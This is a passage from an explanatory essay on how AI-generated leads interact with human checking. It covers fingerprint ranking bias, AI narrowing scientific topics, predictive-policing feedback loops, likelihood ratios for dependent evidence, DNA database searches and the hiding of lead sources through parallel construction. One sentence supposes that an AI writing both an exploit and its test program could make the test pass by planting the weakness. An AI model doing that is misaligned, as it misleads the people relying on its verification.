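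When the software orders the list as usual, this habit is right more often than wrong. Dror and Wertheim's examiners saw low-ranked matches more often than they would have in unaltered lists, so the experiment shows that position influences examiners but does not measure how many errors this causes in practice. However, the examiners did not treat the experiment as a test, so it is better evidence about working habits than most laboratory studies.

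Shorter comparisons are a plausible cause of the misses. In *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 121 examiners over 1,444 difficult comparisons. When examiners missed a match that most of their colleagues recognised, they had usually spent less time on the prints and looked at fewer regions. This is consistent with low-ranked prints getting too little attention, but examiners may also spend less time on a print because they have already decided against it.

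In a well-known false match, the lead changed what examiners saw. In 2004, FBI examiners linked the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023) calls it the first error related to an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) to be reported worldwide. A review of fingerprint analysis by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) quotes an official inquiry into the case. According to the inquiry, after the examiners had found as many as ten unusually similar points, they began to see features in the crime-scene print that were not there but that Mayfield's prints suggested. The police held Mayfield for two weeks before investigators found a better match.

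### The range of topics that scientists study

Scientists who use AI might also concentrate on the questions it handles well. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classed 310,957 of the papers, or 0.75%, as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. The model was trained to recognize AI papers using journals and conferences devoted to AI.

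To compare breadth, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew separate samples of AI papers and other papers from each field and measured how much of the space each sample spanned. The AI papers spanned 4.63% less at the median. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

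Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that people are working in parallel on popular problems without building on each other's results. But the papers citing any one AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of work than those citing a non-AI paper. So the narrowing comes from many AI papers starting in the same places, not from AI papers inspiring a narrower range of later work.

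Hao and colleagues traced this clustering mainly to the abundance of data on the topics where AI papers were concentrated. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority explained almost nothing. Scientists also have a personal reason to move towards such topics, because those who used AI published three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not.

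These comparisons don't establish that AI makes science narrower, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully identify cause and effect. Topics with large datasets may have attracted both AI and many researchers. AI papers could also be narrower than other papers without science becoming narrower. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year on ten topics, then adds 20 AI papers on the two topics with the most data. The AI papers cover only two topics, but the field still covers all ten, and it becomes narrower only if researchers abandon the other eight.

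The measurement has weaknesses too. AI papers share phrases such as "neural network", which may bring them closer together in the space even when their subjects differ. Hao and colleagues checked the classifier against experts' labels on 1,320 papers, and it scored 0.875 on F1, which combines precision and recall. If that sample had the same share of AI papers as the whole collection, it contained only about ten. If it had a larger share, the classifier's precision on the whole collection is probably lower than the test suggests. The study also covers many uses of AI besides searching for leads, including older statistical methods such as principal component analysis.

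### When finds direct the next search

A search can narrow even if nobody becomes less attentive, because people find things only where they look. Predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and those patrols add new records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model this with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer goes to one area, chosen with probability proportional to the incidents on record there, and records any crimes found.

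In one of their simulations, the areas are two parts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 incidents on record. An officer who visits the first area finds an average of 3.69 drug crimes a day, and one who visits the second finds 2.82. If patrols were proportional to these rates, the first area would get 57% of them.

The first area starts with 62% of the records, so it gets 62% of the patrols. On average, the officer adds 0.62 × 3.69, or about 2.3, records a day from the first area and 0.38 × 2.82, or about 1.1, from the second, so 68% of the new records come from the first area. Its share of the records rises, so it gets more patrols, which produce an even larger share of the new records. If 1% of the old records expire each day, as in Ensign and colleagues' simulations, and there is no random variation, the split changes as follows.

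| | Patrols sent to the first area |
|---|---|
| Start | 62% |
| After one year | 76% |
| After two years | 89% |
| After three years | 95% |
| Share that would match the crime rates | 57% |

Eventually all patrols go to the first area. Ensign and colleagues prove that, when records never expire, this happens even if the two crime rates are as close as 10% and 11%. If the rates are equal, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, so the system never detects that the areas have equal crime rates.

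Residents' crime reports can reduce the distortion because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If the reports follow the true crime rates and are weighted the same as crimes the officer finds, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts 60% of patrols in the first area, close to the correct 57%. Outside reports can similarly reduce the distortion in a search for software flaws, as long as outsiders keep looking.

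The remaining error can also be corrected. Ensign and colleagues randomly discard some of the officer's finds, with a larger share discarded from the area that gets more patrols. If the first area gets 62% of patrols, the system keeps only 38% of the finds there and 62% of those in the second area. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates instead of the patrols. This works only if the officer still visits both areas sometimes, and if crimes are discovered at rates that match the true crime rates. Residents of some areas report fewer crimes than others, and the correction can't fix this.

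The policing result comes from a model and simulations, not from police records. The model also assumes that finding crimes doesn't reduce the number left to find the next day. In software, developers fix the flaws that a search finds, so a heavily searched file should yield fewer flaws over time, and a system that follows recent finds may shift to other files. The feedback loop is more likely when an AI retrains on its own confirmed leads. If it never proposes a certain kind of flaw, nobody confirms one, and the next version has no new example of that kind to learn from.

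### When AI widens a search

Without AI, often nobody would have searched at all, whereas the comparison so far has been with people who would have searched well. No team of people could have looked through the 68 million Euclid images, and one of the curl flaws that AISLE's researcher reported had been there since 2001. AuntMinnieEurope's *Standalone mammo CAD uncovers screening misses* describes a Dutch study in which software working alone could have detected more than 10% of the breast cancers that two human readers had both missed. The researchers expected this to add little reading work, since people would look again only at the images the software flagged.

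A team that switches to checking only AI leads can find more cases overall but lose the ones the AI misses. In the running example with 200 misses, the AI proposes 800 of the 1,000 true cases. Suppose the team used to search by hand and found 30% of every kind of case, or 300 in all. After switching, it finds 800, but none of the 60 it used to find among the AI's 200 misses. If those 60 include the most dangerous cases, the team could be worse off despite finding 500 more.

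The total number of finds therefore can't show whether AI has narrowed a search. A better test would randomly assign people to work with or without the AI on material that contains known cases, and report separately how many they find of the cases the AI marks and of those it doesn't. It would repeat the measurements Alberdi and colleagues made, but add random assignment and realistic numbers of cancers. If AI narrows the search, people using it would find fewer of the unmarked cases than people working without it. If AI widens the search, they would find cases that the group without AI never finds.

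Testing whether AI narrows a field of science would require data on all of the field's papers, because AI papers alone can't show whether researchers left other topics. One approach would be to follow scientists before and after they start using AI, and compare them with similar scientists who don't. Another would be to study the release of an AI tool that suits some topics but not others. If the number of papers on the unsuitable topics then fell below its earlier trend, that would be evidence of narrowing. If those topics held steady while new ones appeared, AI would more likely have added to the field's range.

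### Keeping part of the search independent

The simplest remedy for over-reliance is to have people look before they see the AI's output. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) tested this on volunteers. Some saw the prompts together with the mammogram, and others gave an answer first, then saw the prompts and could change it. Those who answered first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. This benefit outweighed any carelessness from knowing that help was coming, a risk other researchers had warned about. However, the volunteers who answered first missed more of the cancers that the software had prompted correctly (11%, compared with 6%), so answering first helps overall only if the AI is wrong often enough.

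People need to record their first answer before they see the AI's output, because an instruction to look first isn't enough. In a study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers had instructions to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output, but they still recognised far fewer of the cancers it hadn't marked than readers without the software did. Fingerprint laboratories have a stricter version called sequential unmasking. AAAS describes an FBI procedure in which examiners record their assessment of the crime-scene print before they see any candidate. This would make it harder to read a suspect's features into the print, as examiners did in the Mayfield case. But it doesn't hide the order of the candidates, so examiners could still give the first one too much weight.

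Stewart and Kukucka report that some examiners want to shuffle the candidates and remove the scores. Dror and Wertheim's results suggest that shuffling would matter more, since their examiners responded to position but not to scores. Shuffling would also take more time, because an examiner could no longer start with the most likely print and would have to examine all 15 carefully.

Warnings are easier to add but work less reliably. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that stressing the software's fallibility helped people find cancers. But *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (2024) found that people made worse decisions when they knew how accurate the software was. A company that adds an accuracy figure to its AI's leads should therefore test whether the figure helps.

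None of these remedies works when there is too much material for anyone to look at first. A team can instead reserve part of its effort for items that the AI did not propose, as tax authorities do with random audits. The policing model shows that such a reserve does more good as a source of unbiased information than as extra searching. Suppose the officer spends 10% of days in an area chosen by coin toss, and all finds still go into one set of records. The first area then ends up with about 82% of patrols instead of all of them, which is still far from 57%. But the finds from the coin-toss days come from the two areas in proportion to their crime rates, so if the police keep those finds separate and set patrols by them, they get the right split.

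The same applies to lead searches, where a random reserve yields very little if misses are rare. A team that also wants more finds could let experts choose part of the reserve, as long as they don't see the leads first. Their finds can't replace the random sample for measuring recall, but they can reveal kinds of cases that the AI doesn't recognise.

In science, the data on neglected topics may not exist yet. If AI moves researchers towards topics with plenty of data, checking more of the existing data won't help the topics that have little. Hao and colleagues suggest building AI systems that help scientists make new observations and run new experiments, as well as analyse existing data.

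## When later evidence corroborates a lead: the probability argument

People who follow up an AI lead usually look for other evidence about it. Police guidance on face recognition requires this. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more", and says officers must corroborate it before they treat anyone as identified. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota argues that such warnings have failed to prevent wrongful arrests. One possible reason is that evidence can agree with a lead but add little support for it. How much it adds depends on how often the same evidence would turn up if the lead were false.

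### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the finding if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says how to use it:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4, for example, are a probability of 20%. When there are two findings, A and B, the rule becomes

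odds after both = odds before × (likelihood ratio of A) × (likelihood ratio of B, given A)

The last factor compares how often B turns up when the hypothesis is true with how often it does when the hypothesis is false, counting only cases in which A has already turned up. If A and B are conditionally independent, A makes no difference to either frequency, so B has the same weight as it would alone. We can safely multiply the two separate weights only in that case.

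The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example with invented figures. The odds of a defendant's guilt start at 1 to 1,000. Hair from the crime scene is the same colour as the defendant's, which is 40 times as likely if he is guilty. His DNA also matches, which is 200 times as likely if he is guilty. If hair colour and DNA profile are independent, the two findings raise the odds to 8 to 1. If the profile included the genes that determine hair colour, however, almost anyone who matched it would have the right hair, guilty or not. The hair would then add nothing, and the odds would be only 1 to 5.

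### A witness and a look-alike

Suppose a face search of millions of photographs turns up a man who resembles the culprit in a security video. The police put his photograph in a line-up with several fillers, people they know to be innocent, and a witness picks him. The numbers in this example are invented.

| The man in the line-up | Chance that the witness picks him | Likelihood ratio of the pick |
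|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 70% | |
| Innocent, chosen at random | 5% | 70 / 5 = 14 |
| Innocent, but a look-alike | 40% | 70 / 40 = 1.75 |

If the odds of guilt before the line-up were 1 to 4 (20%), a factor of 14 would raise them to 3.5 to 1 (78%), and a factor of 1.75 would raise them to only 0.44 to 1 (30%). The correct figure is 30%, because if this man is innocent, he is in the line-up only because he looks like the culprit. The 20% already takes his resemblance into account, and a factor of 14 would count it again.

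A juror who doesn't know about the face search will use 14. They will assume the man is an ordinary suspect, whom a witness would seldom pick by accident if he were innocent. Even if the witness is honest and the police run the line-up properly, the juror will overrate the result because they don't know how the police found him.

The face search might also raise the chance that a witness picks a guilty man, since it tends to find culprits whose photographs are good likenesses. But the witness's pick would still be weak evidence, because even if witnesses picked every guilty man, the ratio would be only 100 / 40, or 2.5.

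The real figures will vary with the witness, the image and the database, but the mechanism is plausible. Moy, in *Facing Injustice*, warns that an innocent person found by a face search may look so much like the culprit that a witness can't tell them apart. Line-ups offer little protection against this. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* (2026) explains that fillers should fit the witness's general description. A look-alike fits the culprit's actual face, so he resembles the culprit much more closely than fillers chosen to fit "a man in his thirties with a short beard". According to *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* (2023), good fillers draw mistaken picks away from an innocent suspect, and that protection disappears when the suspect stands out.

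Police could also take the fillers from the face search, so that everyone in the line-up is a look-alike. Witnesses who have to guess would then spread their guesses over all of them. If the chance of picking an innocent suspect fell to 10%, and the chance of picking a guilty one fell to 50% because the choice was harder, the ratio would be 5, which is less than 14 but much better than 1.75.

The sequence in the example does occur. Slides on face recognition from Courthouse Libraries BC, a Canadian legal library service, describe the case of Beau Burgess. A search mistakenly matched him to an image, and an eyewitness identified him from a pack of photographs. The slides advise lawyers to ask whether an eyewitness was the only corroboration.

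### How independence fails

The look-alike example is one of three common ways a lead and a later finding can fail to be independent, and each needs a different remedy.

#### The search selected for what the check tests

A face search picks out people who look like the perpetrator, and a witness then judges them by the same resemblance. Similarly, an AI may flag a piece of code because it resembles past flaws, and a reviewer may then confirm it for the same reason. In both cases, the false leads that reach the person checking are the ones most likely to fool that kind of check.

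Better corroboration comes from evidence that played no part in the search. Suppose phone records place the suspect near the robbery, as they would for 80% of guilty men and 2% of innocent ones. An innocent look-alike is no more likely than other innocent men to have been nearby, at least if the database covers a wide area. The records therefore keep their full weight and would multiply the odds of guilt by 40, from 1:4 to 10:1 in the example.

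#### The checker knew about the lead

A checker who knows about a lead may be swayed by it, as fingerprint examiners were by a print's place on the computer's list. Suppose an examiner who doesn't know about the lead declares a match for 90% of true pairs and 2% of false ones, a ratio of 45. If knowing about the lead raises these figures to 95% and 20%, the examiner catches slightly more true matches, but the ratio falls to 4.75.

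Witnesses can be influenced in the same way. Garvie (2023) describes a case in which a witness received the search's "possible match" in a text message. In a court brief on the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in Detroit, the ACLU (2024) argues that an identification based only on a face search result is inherently suggestive.

In *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, Donnelly and Friedman (1999) point out that a DNA match may lead police and witnesses to confirm what it suggests, and that an eyewitness identification may also affect the people who run the DNA test.

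Withholding the lead from the checker restores the examiner's ratio of 45, but it doesn't help when the face search has returned a look-alike. A witness who has never heard of the search will still pick him 40% of the time.

#### Both findings rest on the same source

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a face search. Garvie reports that the person who then picked him from a line-up had not seen the theft but had watched the security footage. The image used in the face search came from the same footage. If poor lighting or blur made the thief look like Williams, it could mislead both the program and the viewer. Similarly, two programs that check citations against the same incomplete index will both report a genuine paper as fabricated if the index doesn't include it.

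Courts have made this mistake without AI. At the trial of Sally Clark in Britain, a paediatrician put the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths, which assumes that the deaths are independent, but they could share a genetic or environmental cause. If one death raised the chance of a second to 1 in 100 (an invented figure), the chance of both would be about 1 in 850,000. The court convicted Clark of murdering her two sons, but an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

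Even 1 in 850,000 would not be the chance that she was innocent. Two murders in one family are also very rare, and the jury needed to compare the two explanations. The prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the chance of the evidence if someone is innocent with the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. In the line-up example, a 5% chance of picking a random innocent man does not make the man picked 95% likely to be guilty. If the odds of his guilt were 1 to 99 beforehand, an identification that multiplied them by 14 would raise the probability that he is guilty to only 12%.

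### Conclusive checks and judgement checks

An obvious objection is that a working exploit, a valid proof or a bag of drugs in a car is just as real regardless of what prompted the search. An engineer who runs an exploit and takes control of a program doesn't need to know whether the idea came from an AI or a colleague.

The objection is right about these checks, as the likelihood ratio shows. They are conclusive checks, whose results don't depend on the checker's judgement. A false lead almost never passes one, however convincing it is. Comparing two faces is a judgement check, which depends on a person's interpretation, and a convincing false lead passes it more often than a random one. Where a conclusive check is available, a team should use it and worry less about who knew what.

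Some checks are less conclusive than they look. If an AI writes both the exploit and the test program that runs it, the test may succeed because the AI put the weakness there. An engineer has to run the exploit on the real program. Even a conclusive check settles only a narrow question. Drugs in a car don't prove that the driver knew about them, and a computer can confirm a proof without confirming that the formal statement is the theorem people wanted. The DNA Advisory Board's *Statistical and Population Genetics Issues* (2000) separates the question of who left a sample from that of who is guilty. Deciding whether an exploitable bug is serious enough to count as a vulnerability also takes judgement, as curl's maintainers found when they rejected most of an AI's "confirmed" flaws.

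More importantly, the reality of a find says nothing about what the search missed, so even 800 working exploits would leave recall unknown.

A successful search does not show how many similar leads failed. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 cars, and police search them all and find drugs in 20. If only those 20 cases reach court, the AI will appear to have been right every time, and the police may cite that record to justify the next search. But the chance of finding drugs in the next flagged car is about 2%, and police have already searched 980 drivers' cars and found none.

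Finding drugs doesn't make the search lawful. Courts decide whether it was lawful based on what the police knew beforehand, using their own rules about where evidence came from.

### Does searching many people weaken a match?

Forensic statisticians have argued since the 1990s about whether the number of people searched affects the weight of a DNA match. When police have DNA from a crime scene but no suspect, they may compare it with a database and find one person who matches. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) calls this person a "cold" suspect, as opposed to a "hot" one whom other evidence already pointed to. The question is whether the match is weaker evidence against a cold suspect than it would be against a hot one.

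Two committees of the US National Research Council thought that a DNA match is weaker evidence when it comes from a database search. In 1992, the first recommended telling the jury only about additional DNA markers that the laboratory tested after the match. In 1996, the second recommended multiplying the probability of a chance match by the number of people in the database. Anders Stockmarr defended this adjustment in 1999 using likelihood ratios. Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, had used likelihood ratios to conclude instead that the search makes the match slightly stronger evidence.

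#### The two calculations

The DNA Advisory Board, which advised the FBI, gives an example that shows how the two sides differ. The only evidence at a murder scene is a cigarette butt, with a DNA profile that one person in 100,000 shares. The police search a database of 100,000 people and find exactly one match. To complete the example, suppose that another 1,000,000 people outside the database could have left the butt, and that before the search everyone in both groups was equally likely to have done so.

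Let p be the probability of a chance match, n the number of people in the database, and N the number of possible sources outside it. Stockmarr asks whether the source is anyone in the database. If so, one match is what we would expect, and if not, one of the n people must have matched by chance. The likelihood ratio is

1 / (n × p)

Balding and Donnelly ask whether the source is the man who matched. He is certain to match if he is the source, and has a probability p of matching if he isn't. The search has also eliminated everyone else in the database, which makes him a little more likely to be the source. When everyone is equally likely beforehand, the likelihood ratio is

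(1 / p) × (1 + (n − 1) / N)

| | Stockmarr | Balding and Donnelly |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the source in the database? | Is this man the source? |
| Odds before the search | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,099,999 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | about 110,000 |
| Odds after the search | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |

The likelihood ratios differ by a factor of 110,000, but the odds after the search are the same. Once only one person in the database matches, "the source is in the database" and "the source is this man" mean the same thing. We can check the result by counting. About ten of the million people outside the database should match by chance. The man is therefore one of about 11 people who could have left the butt, so the probability that he did is 9%.

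#### Which figure should a jury hear?

Balding and Donnelly's question fits a trial better, because the court is trying one man, not everyone in the database. They also show that dividing by the size of the database leads to absurd results. If the database included everyone on Earth and only one person matched, that person must be the source, laboratory errors aside, yet the adjustment would make the match worthless. A suspect with a matching profile could also demand a search of every available database, then claim that finding no one else had weakened the case.

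The 1996 committee compared the search to repeating a coin-tossing experiment. If you toss 20 fair coins often enough, all 20 will eventually land heads at once. Donnelly and Friedman instead compare it to someone dropping a biased coin into a piggy bank, and a tester taking out a handful of coins and tossing each one 20 times. One coin lands heads every time and the others about half the time. The ordinary results from the other coins make it slightly more likely that the coin that always landed heads is the biased one.

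The DNA Advisory Board nevertheless preferred Stockmarr's figure. It worried that jurors who heard "100,000 times more likely" would think the case was nearly proved, even though nothing else connected the man with the murder. American courts did not use Bayesian reasoning for DNA evidence, so nobody would tell the jurors to start from odds of one in a million. Donnelly and Friedman fear instead that jurors will hear Stockmarr's ratio of 1 and, because they are thinking about the defendant, treat the match as no evidence.

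Both fears are reasonable, since each ratio is misleading without its starting odds. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (2003) recommends concentrating on the odds after the search, which are the same whichever ratio is used with its own starting odds. An expert usually can't state those odds, because they depend on the rest of the evidence. But an expert could tell the jury, for example, to expect about ten other people in the area to match, which gives them the same information without either ratio.

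The choice matters in real trials. Police found John Puckett by searching 338,000 profiles for a match in a case from 1972. The prosecution's expert said that one man in 1.1 million would match by chance, while a defence expert multiplied this by the size of the database and got about one in three. If another million men could have left the traces, the odds that Puckett left them would be about 1.1 to 1, before considering any other evidence. It would be hard to tell from either expert's figure alone that the case was this close.

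#### From DNA to faces

Balding and Donnelly also consider a weak eyewitness identification that could come before or after the DNA match. They argue that the combined evidence is equally strong either way, provided the identification and the match are independent. So evidence is not weaker just because it was found after a lead.

A DNA search usually meets this condition and a face search doesn't. Sharing a few DNA markers with the culprit doesn't make an unrelated man look like him. If a witness who knew nothing of the match picked the man in the cigarette case, the pick would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 10 by its full weight of 14, giving 1.4 to 1, or 58%. If a face search had produced the same starting odds, the pick would raise them to only 0.175 to 1, or 15%.

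The size of the database also matters more for faces. A DNA search may find nobody, and each person it tests has the same small chance of matching by accident. A ranked face search always puts somebody at the top, and the more faces it searches, the more the closest innocent match will look like the culprit. Suppose one innocent person in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness 40% of the time. A database of 1,000 people will probably contain no such person, but a database of ten million will contain about 100. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but if it doesn't, the search is more likely to return someone a witness would mistake for the culprit, which makes a later identification weaker evidence.

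#### Searching for any pattern

A search can also try many patterns on each person. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks everyone in a city of a million innocent people for 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as having visited a certain place. Each attribute fits an innocent person 0.5% of the time. The chance that someone has 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But the system flags anyone with any 15 or more of the 1,000, and the chance of that is about 1 in 4,400, so it would flag about 226 innocent people.

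An investigator who sees only one flagged person and a list of 15 matching attributes might calculate the probability of matching that particular list by chance, and conclude that coincidence is impossible. The correct probability depends on how many other lists would also have caused an alert. If the city also contains one culprit, whom the system is certain to flag, each flagged person has about a 1 in 227 chance of being the culprit.

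Pollanen argues that this resolves the DNA dispute, because chance matches are rare in DNA searches and common in mass screening. The distinction is useful, but the two likelihood ratios in the DNA example already led to the same odds without it. Balding and Donnelly's method also gives the right answer for the city if it uses 1 in 4,400, not 3 in 10^35, as the probability of a chance match.

### When dependent evidence still has weight

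Dependent evidence can still have value. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann show that when nobody knows whether the instruments are reliable, getting the same result twice from one instrument can be better evidence than getting it from two different instruments. This is an exception to scientists' general preference for varied evidence.

In a simple version of their model, a reliable source always gives the right answer, and an unreliable one ignores the facts and answers "yes" at random. Suppose each source has a 20% chance of being reliable. Two "yes" answers then have these likelihood ratios:

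| An unreliable source says "yes" | Two separate sources | The same source twice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 5.1 | 7.25 |
| 50% of the time | 2.25 | 2 |

In the first row, asking the same source again gives stronger evidence than asking a separate source. An unreliable source seldom says "yes" twice in a row, so the second "yes" is also evidence that the source is reliable. In the second row, unreliable sources say "yes" so often that a repeated "yes" is weaker evidence of reliability, and asking a separate source is better.

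This works only if an unreliable source makes a new random error each time. A deterministic face-recognition program will return the same look-alike every time it runs on the same photograph, so a second run adds nothing. AI agents that make different choices on each run are somewhere in between. Few of an agent's false alarms will recur if they come from chance misreadings, but most will if they come from a fixed misunderstanding of the code, so a flaw reported twice deserves more confidence in the first case.

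The philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a similar problem with people in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Suppose a novice has to decide whether to believe a claim that many experts accept. If the experts all simply repeat a guru, they would agree whether the guru was right or wrong. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many of them there are, and adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. But an expert who is only partly independent still adds weight if they are more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

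Suppose a second reviewer reads the first one's report and endorses 95% of the correct verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones. The endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 95 / 70, or about 1.4, so it is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. It deserves less weight than it would if the second reviewer had worked alone. The second review may still be worthwhile because it catches 30% of the errors.

A team can often measure this weight from its own records. Suppose it has conclusively checked 200 of an AI's leads and found 100 true and 100 false, and a second run of the AI repeats 60 of the true ones and 15 of the false ones. For similar leads from the same system, a repeat then has a likelihood ratio of about 4. The ratio concerns only items the AI has already proposed, so the team doesn't have to search the excluded pool. But it needs to keep records of the false leads, because without them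 it can't estimate how often the AI repeats a false lead.

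## Parallel construction and AI leads left out of the record

A team can judge how much weight to give a repeated result only if it knows where each lead came from and what happened to the leads that failed. Police and prosecutors sometimes keep both out of the record. In parallel construction, investigators who already know their target build a second trail of evidence to it so they never have to disclose the first. US drug agents used this method long before AI, and it can also hide a lead that came from AI.

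### From a secret tip to a traffic stop

Human Rights Watch's *When the US Government Hides Evidence* describes an Arizona case. Government officials hid a GPS tracker on a suspect's rental car without a warrant, which broke Arizona law. A federal official then told police near Flagstaff to find a reason to pull the car over and search it. The police stopped the driver over a temporary paper licence plate in the window, had a drug-detecting dog sniff the car, and found drugs. In court, the government presented the investigation as if it had begun with the licence plate. The driver went to prison without knowing about the tracker, which became known only during a later federal trial.

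Police call these "wall stops" or "whisper stops". Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* (2018) describes the usual sequence, based on court decisions. Someone with a tip asks a state or local officer to stop a particular vehicle, sometimes without explaining why. The officer watches for a traffic violation, such as speeding or failing to signal. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Whren v. United States*, the violation makes the stop lawful whatever the officer's real motive. The officer then asks to search the vehicle or calls for a drug-detection dog. If drugs turn up, the written account can begin with the traffic violation and leave out the tip.

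Reason's *How Cops Hide Surveillance Snooping From Courts* describes an elaborate ruse by drug agents and local police to search the car of Alverez-Tejeda, whom the agents had found through surveillance and wiretaps. They staged a traffic accident, then a theft of the car and a high-speed chase. Even the judge who signed the search warrant didn't know about the ruse. A federal appeals court upheld the operation in 2007.

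Agents can also hide where they found a record by obtaining it again from another source. The Hemisphere programme gave the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) access to huge numbers of AT&T call records. According to a government presentation, agents who found a useful record there could subpoena the same record to avoid revealing the programme. The second copy looks like the result of an ordinary inquiry but adds no new evidence.

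### Why nobody knows how common it is

The practice became widely known in August 2013, when Shiffman and Cooke's Reuters article *DEA Special Operations Division Covers Up Surveillance Used To Investigate Americans* reported that a secretive DEA unit was passing tips to police across the country. The tips came from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a database of telephone records. Documents that Reuters reviewed directed agents to hide the origins of such investigations from defence lawyers, and sometimes from prosecutors and judges.

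Human Rights Watch investigated parallel construction from April 2016 to October 2017, using records from 95 court cases, 24 interviews and several hundred pages of government documents. The government documents show what agencies intended. One from 1983 includes a proposal to "build a firebreak in the evidentiary [trail]" leading back to intelligence sources, and DEA training notes from 2007 present parallel construction as an accepted way to shield information from disclosure. The court files show that particular stops took place, but neither source can show what share of criminal cases began with a hidden tip.

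Officials who might know how often parallel construction is used give different accounts. Robert Litt, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, told Human Rights Watch that it occurs in a small minority of criminal cases. An unnamed senior DEA official told Reuters that agents use it every day. Arthur Rizer, a former prosecutor who worked in the DEA unit, said that using its tips in prosecutions was "a daily affair". These statements may all be true, since a technique can be used every day somewhere in the country and still affect a small share of cases.

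Counting cases in court records doesn't show how often this happens. Many defendants plead guilty before a judge writes an opinion, and many opinions never reach a public database. Most known cases came to light because the government chose to admit what it had done or failed to conceal it. In one New Mexico trial, the DEA's involvement emerged because an officer had mentioned a "whisper stop from DEA" to a dispatcher without realising that the line was being recorded.

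Suspicion can also be wrong, or right but impossible to prove. In another New Mexico case, security cameras recorded a DEA agent boarding a bus during a layover while the passengers were away. When they returned, the agent asked one man for permission to search his bag and found methamphetamine. The defence argued that the agent had already searched the bag secretly, but the footage didn't show the inside of the bus and the judge rejected the motion. Human Rights Watch thinks the case looks like parallel construction but acknowledges that it can't prove this, so not all of the 95 cases are confirmed examples.

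### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for hiding a source is that disclosure could get someone killed or end an operation. A Georgia state trooper testified that he had used a traffic violation as cover so that the driver would not suspect there was an informant. Other sources, such as a wiretap on a network that is still shipping drugs, are valuable only while they remain secret. According to DEA training notes, the agency must protect sources and methods to keep receiving intelligence.

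Courts accept part of this argument. In *Roviaro v. United States*, the Supreme Court recognised that the government may sometimes withhold an informant's identity. Litt adds that defendants have no general right to challenge government activity that did not lead to the evidence against them.

Former agents have also defended the practice by saying that nobody falsifies evidence or presents illegally obtained material in court. The drugs in a wall stop are real, and the traffic violation usually is too. But in the Arizona case, police found the drugs by following an unlawful tracker, which contradicts the claim about illegally obtained material. And in one case where an appeals court upheld the stop, officers had falsely told the driver that they had seen a violation.

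A report can lead readers to a false conclusion by where it begins, even if every statement in it is true. The government can protect an informant without deceiving the judge. It can ask a court to examine sensitive material privately, or give the defence a summary, as the Classified Information Procedures Act allows for classified evidence.

### The legal rules that depend on the true history

US judges normally exclude evidence that police obtained through an unlawful search, along with further evidence the search led them to. Lawyers call the further evidence "fruit of the poisonous tree". The rule exists mainly to deter police from breaking the law. The table sets out two of its exceptions and two rules about honesty towards judges and defendants.

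| Rule | Question for the judge | Effect of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent source | Did police also obtain the evidence by a lawful route that owed nothing to the unlawful one? | The judge knows of only one route and has nothing to compare it with |
| Inevitable discovery | Would police have found the evidence anyway, without the unlawful search? | The judge doesn't know there was an unlawful search |
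| *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) | Did an officer mislead the judge who issued a warrant, and is there enough evidence for the warrant without the misleading part? | The defendant can't identify what was false or missing |
| *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) | Did prosecutors disclose evidence that favours the defendant? | The defendant doesn't know what to ask for, and the prosecutor may not know it exists |

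A second path to the evidence is independent if it would have led there even if the first had never happened. If customs officers who knew nothing about the Arizona tracker had already arranged to search the car, they would have found the drugs without it. The Flagstaff police would not have, because nobody would have asked them to stop that car. *Whren* doesn't answer this objection, because the Supreme Court was deciding whether a traffic stop was lawful, not whether police could use one to disguise the source of evidence from an earlier search.

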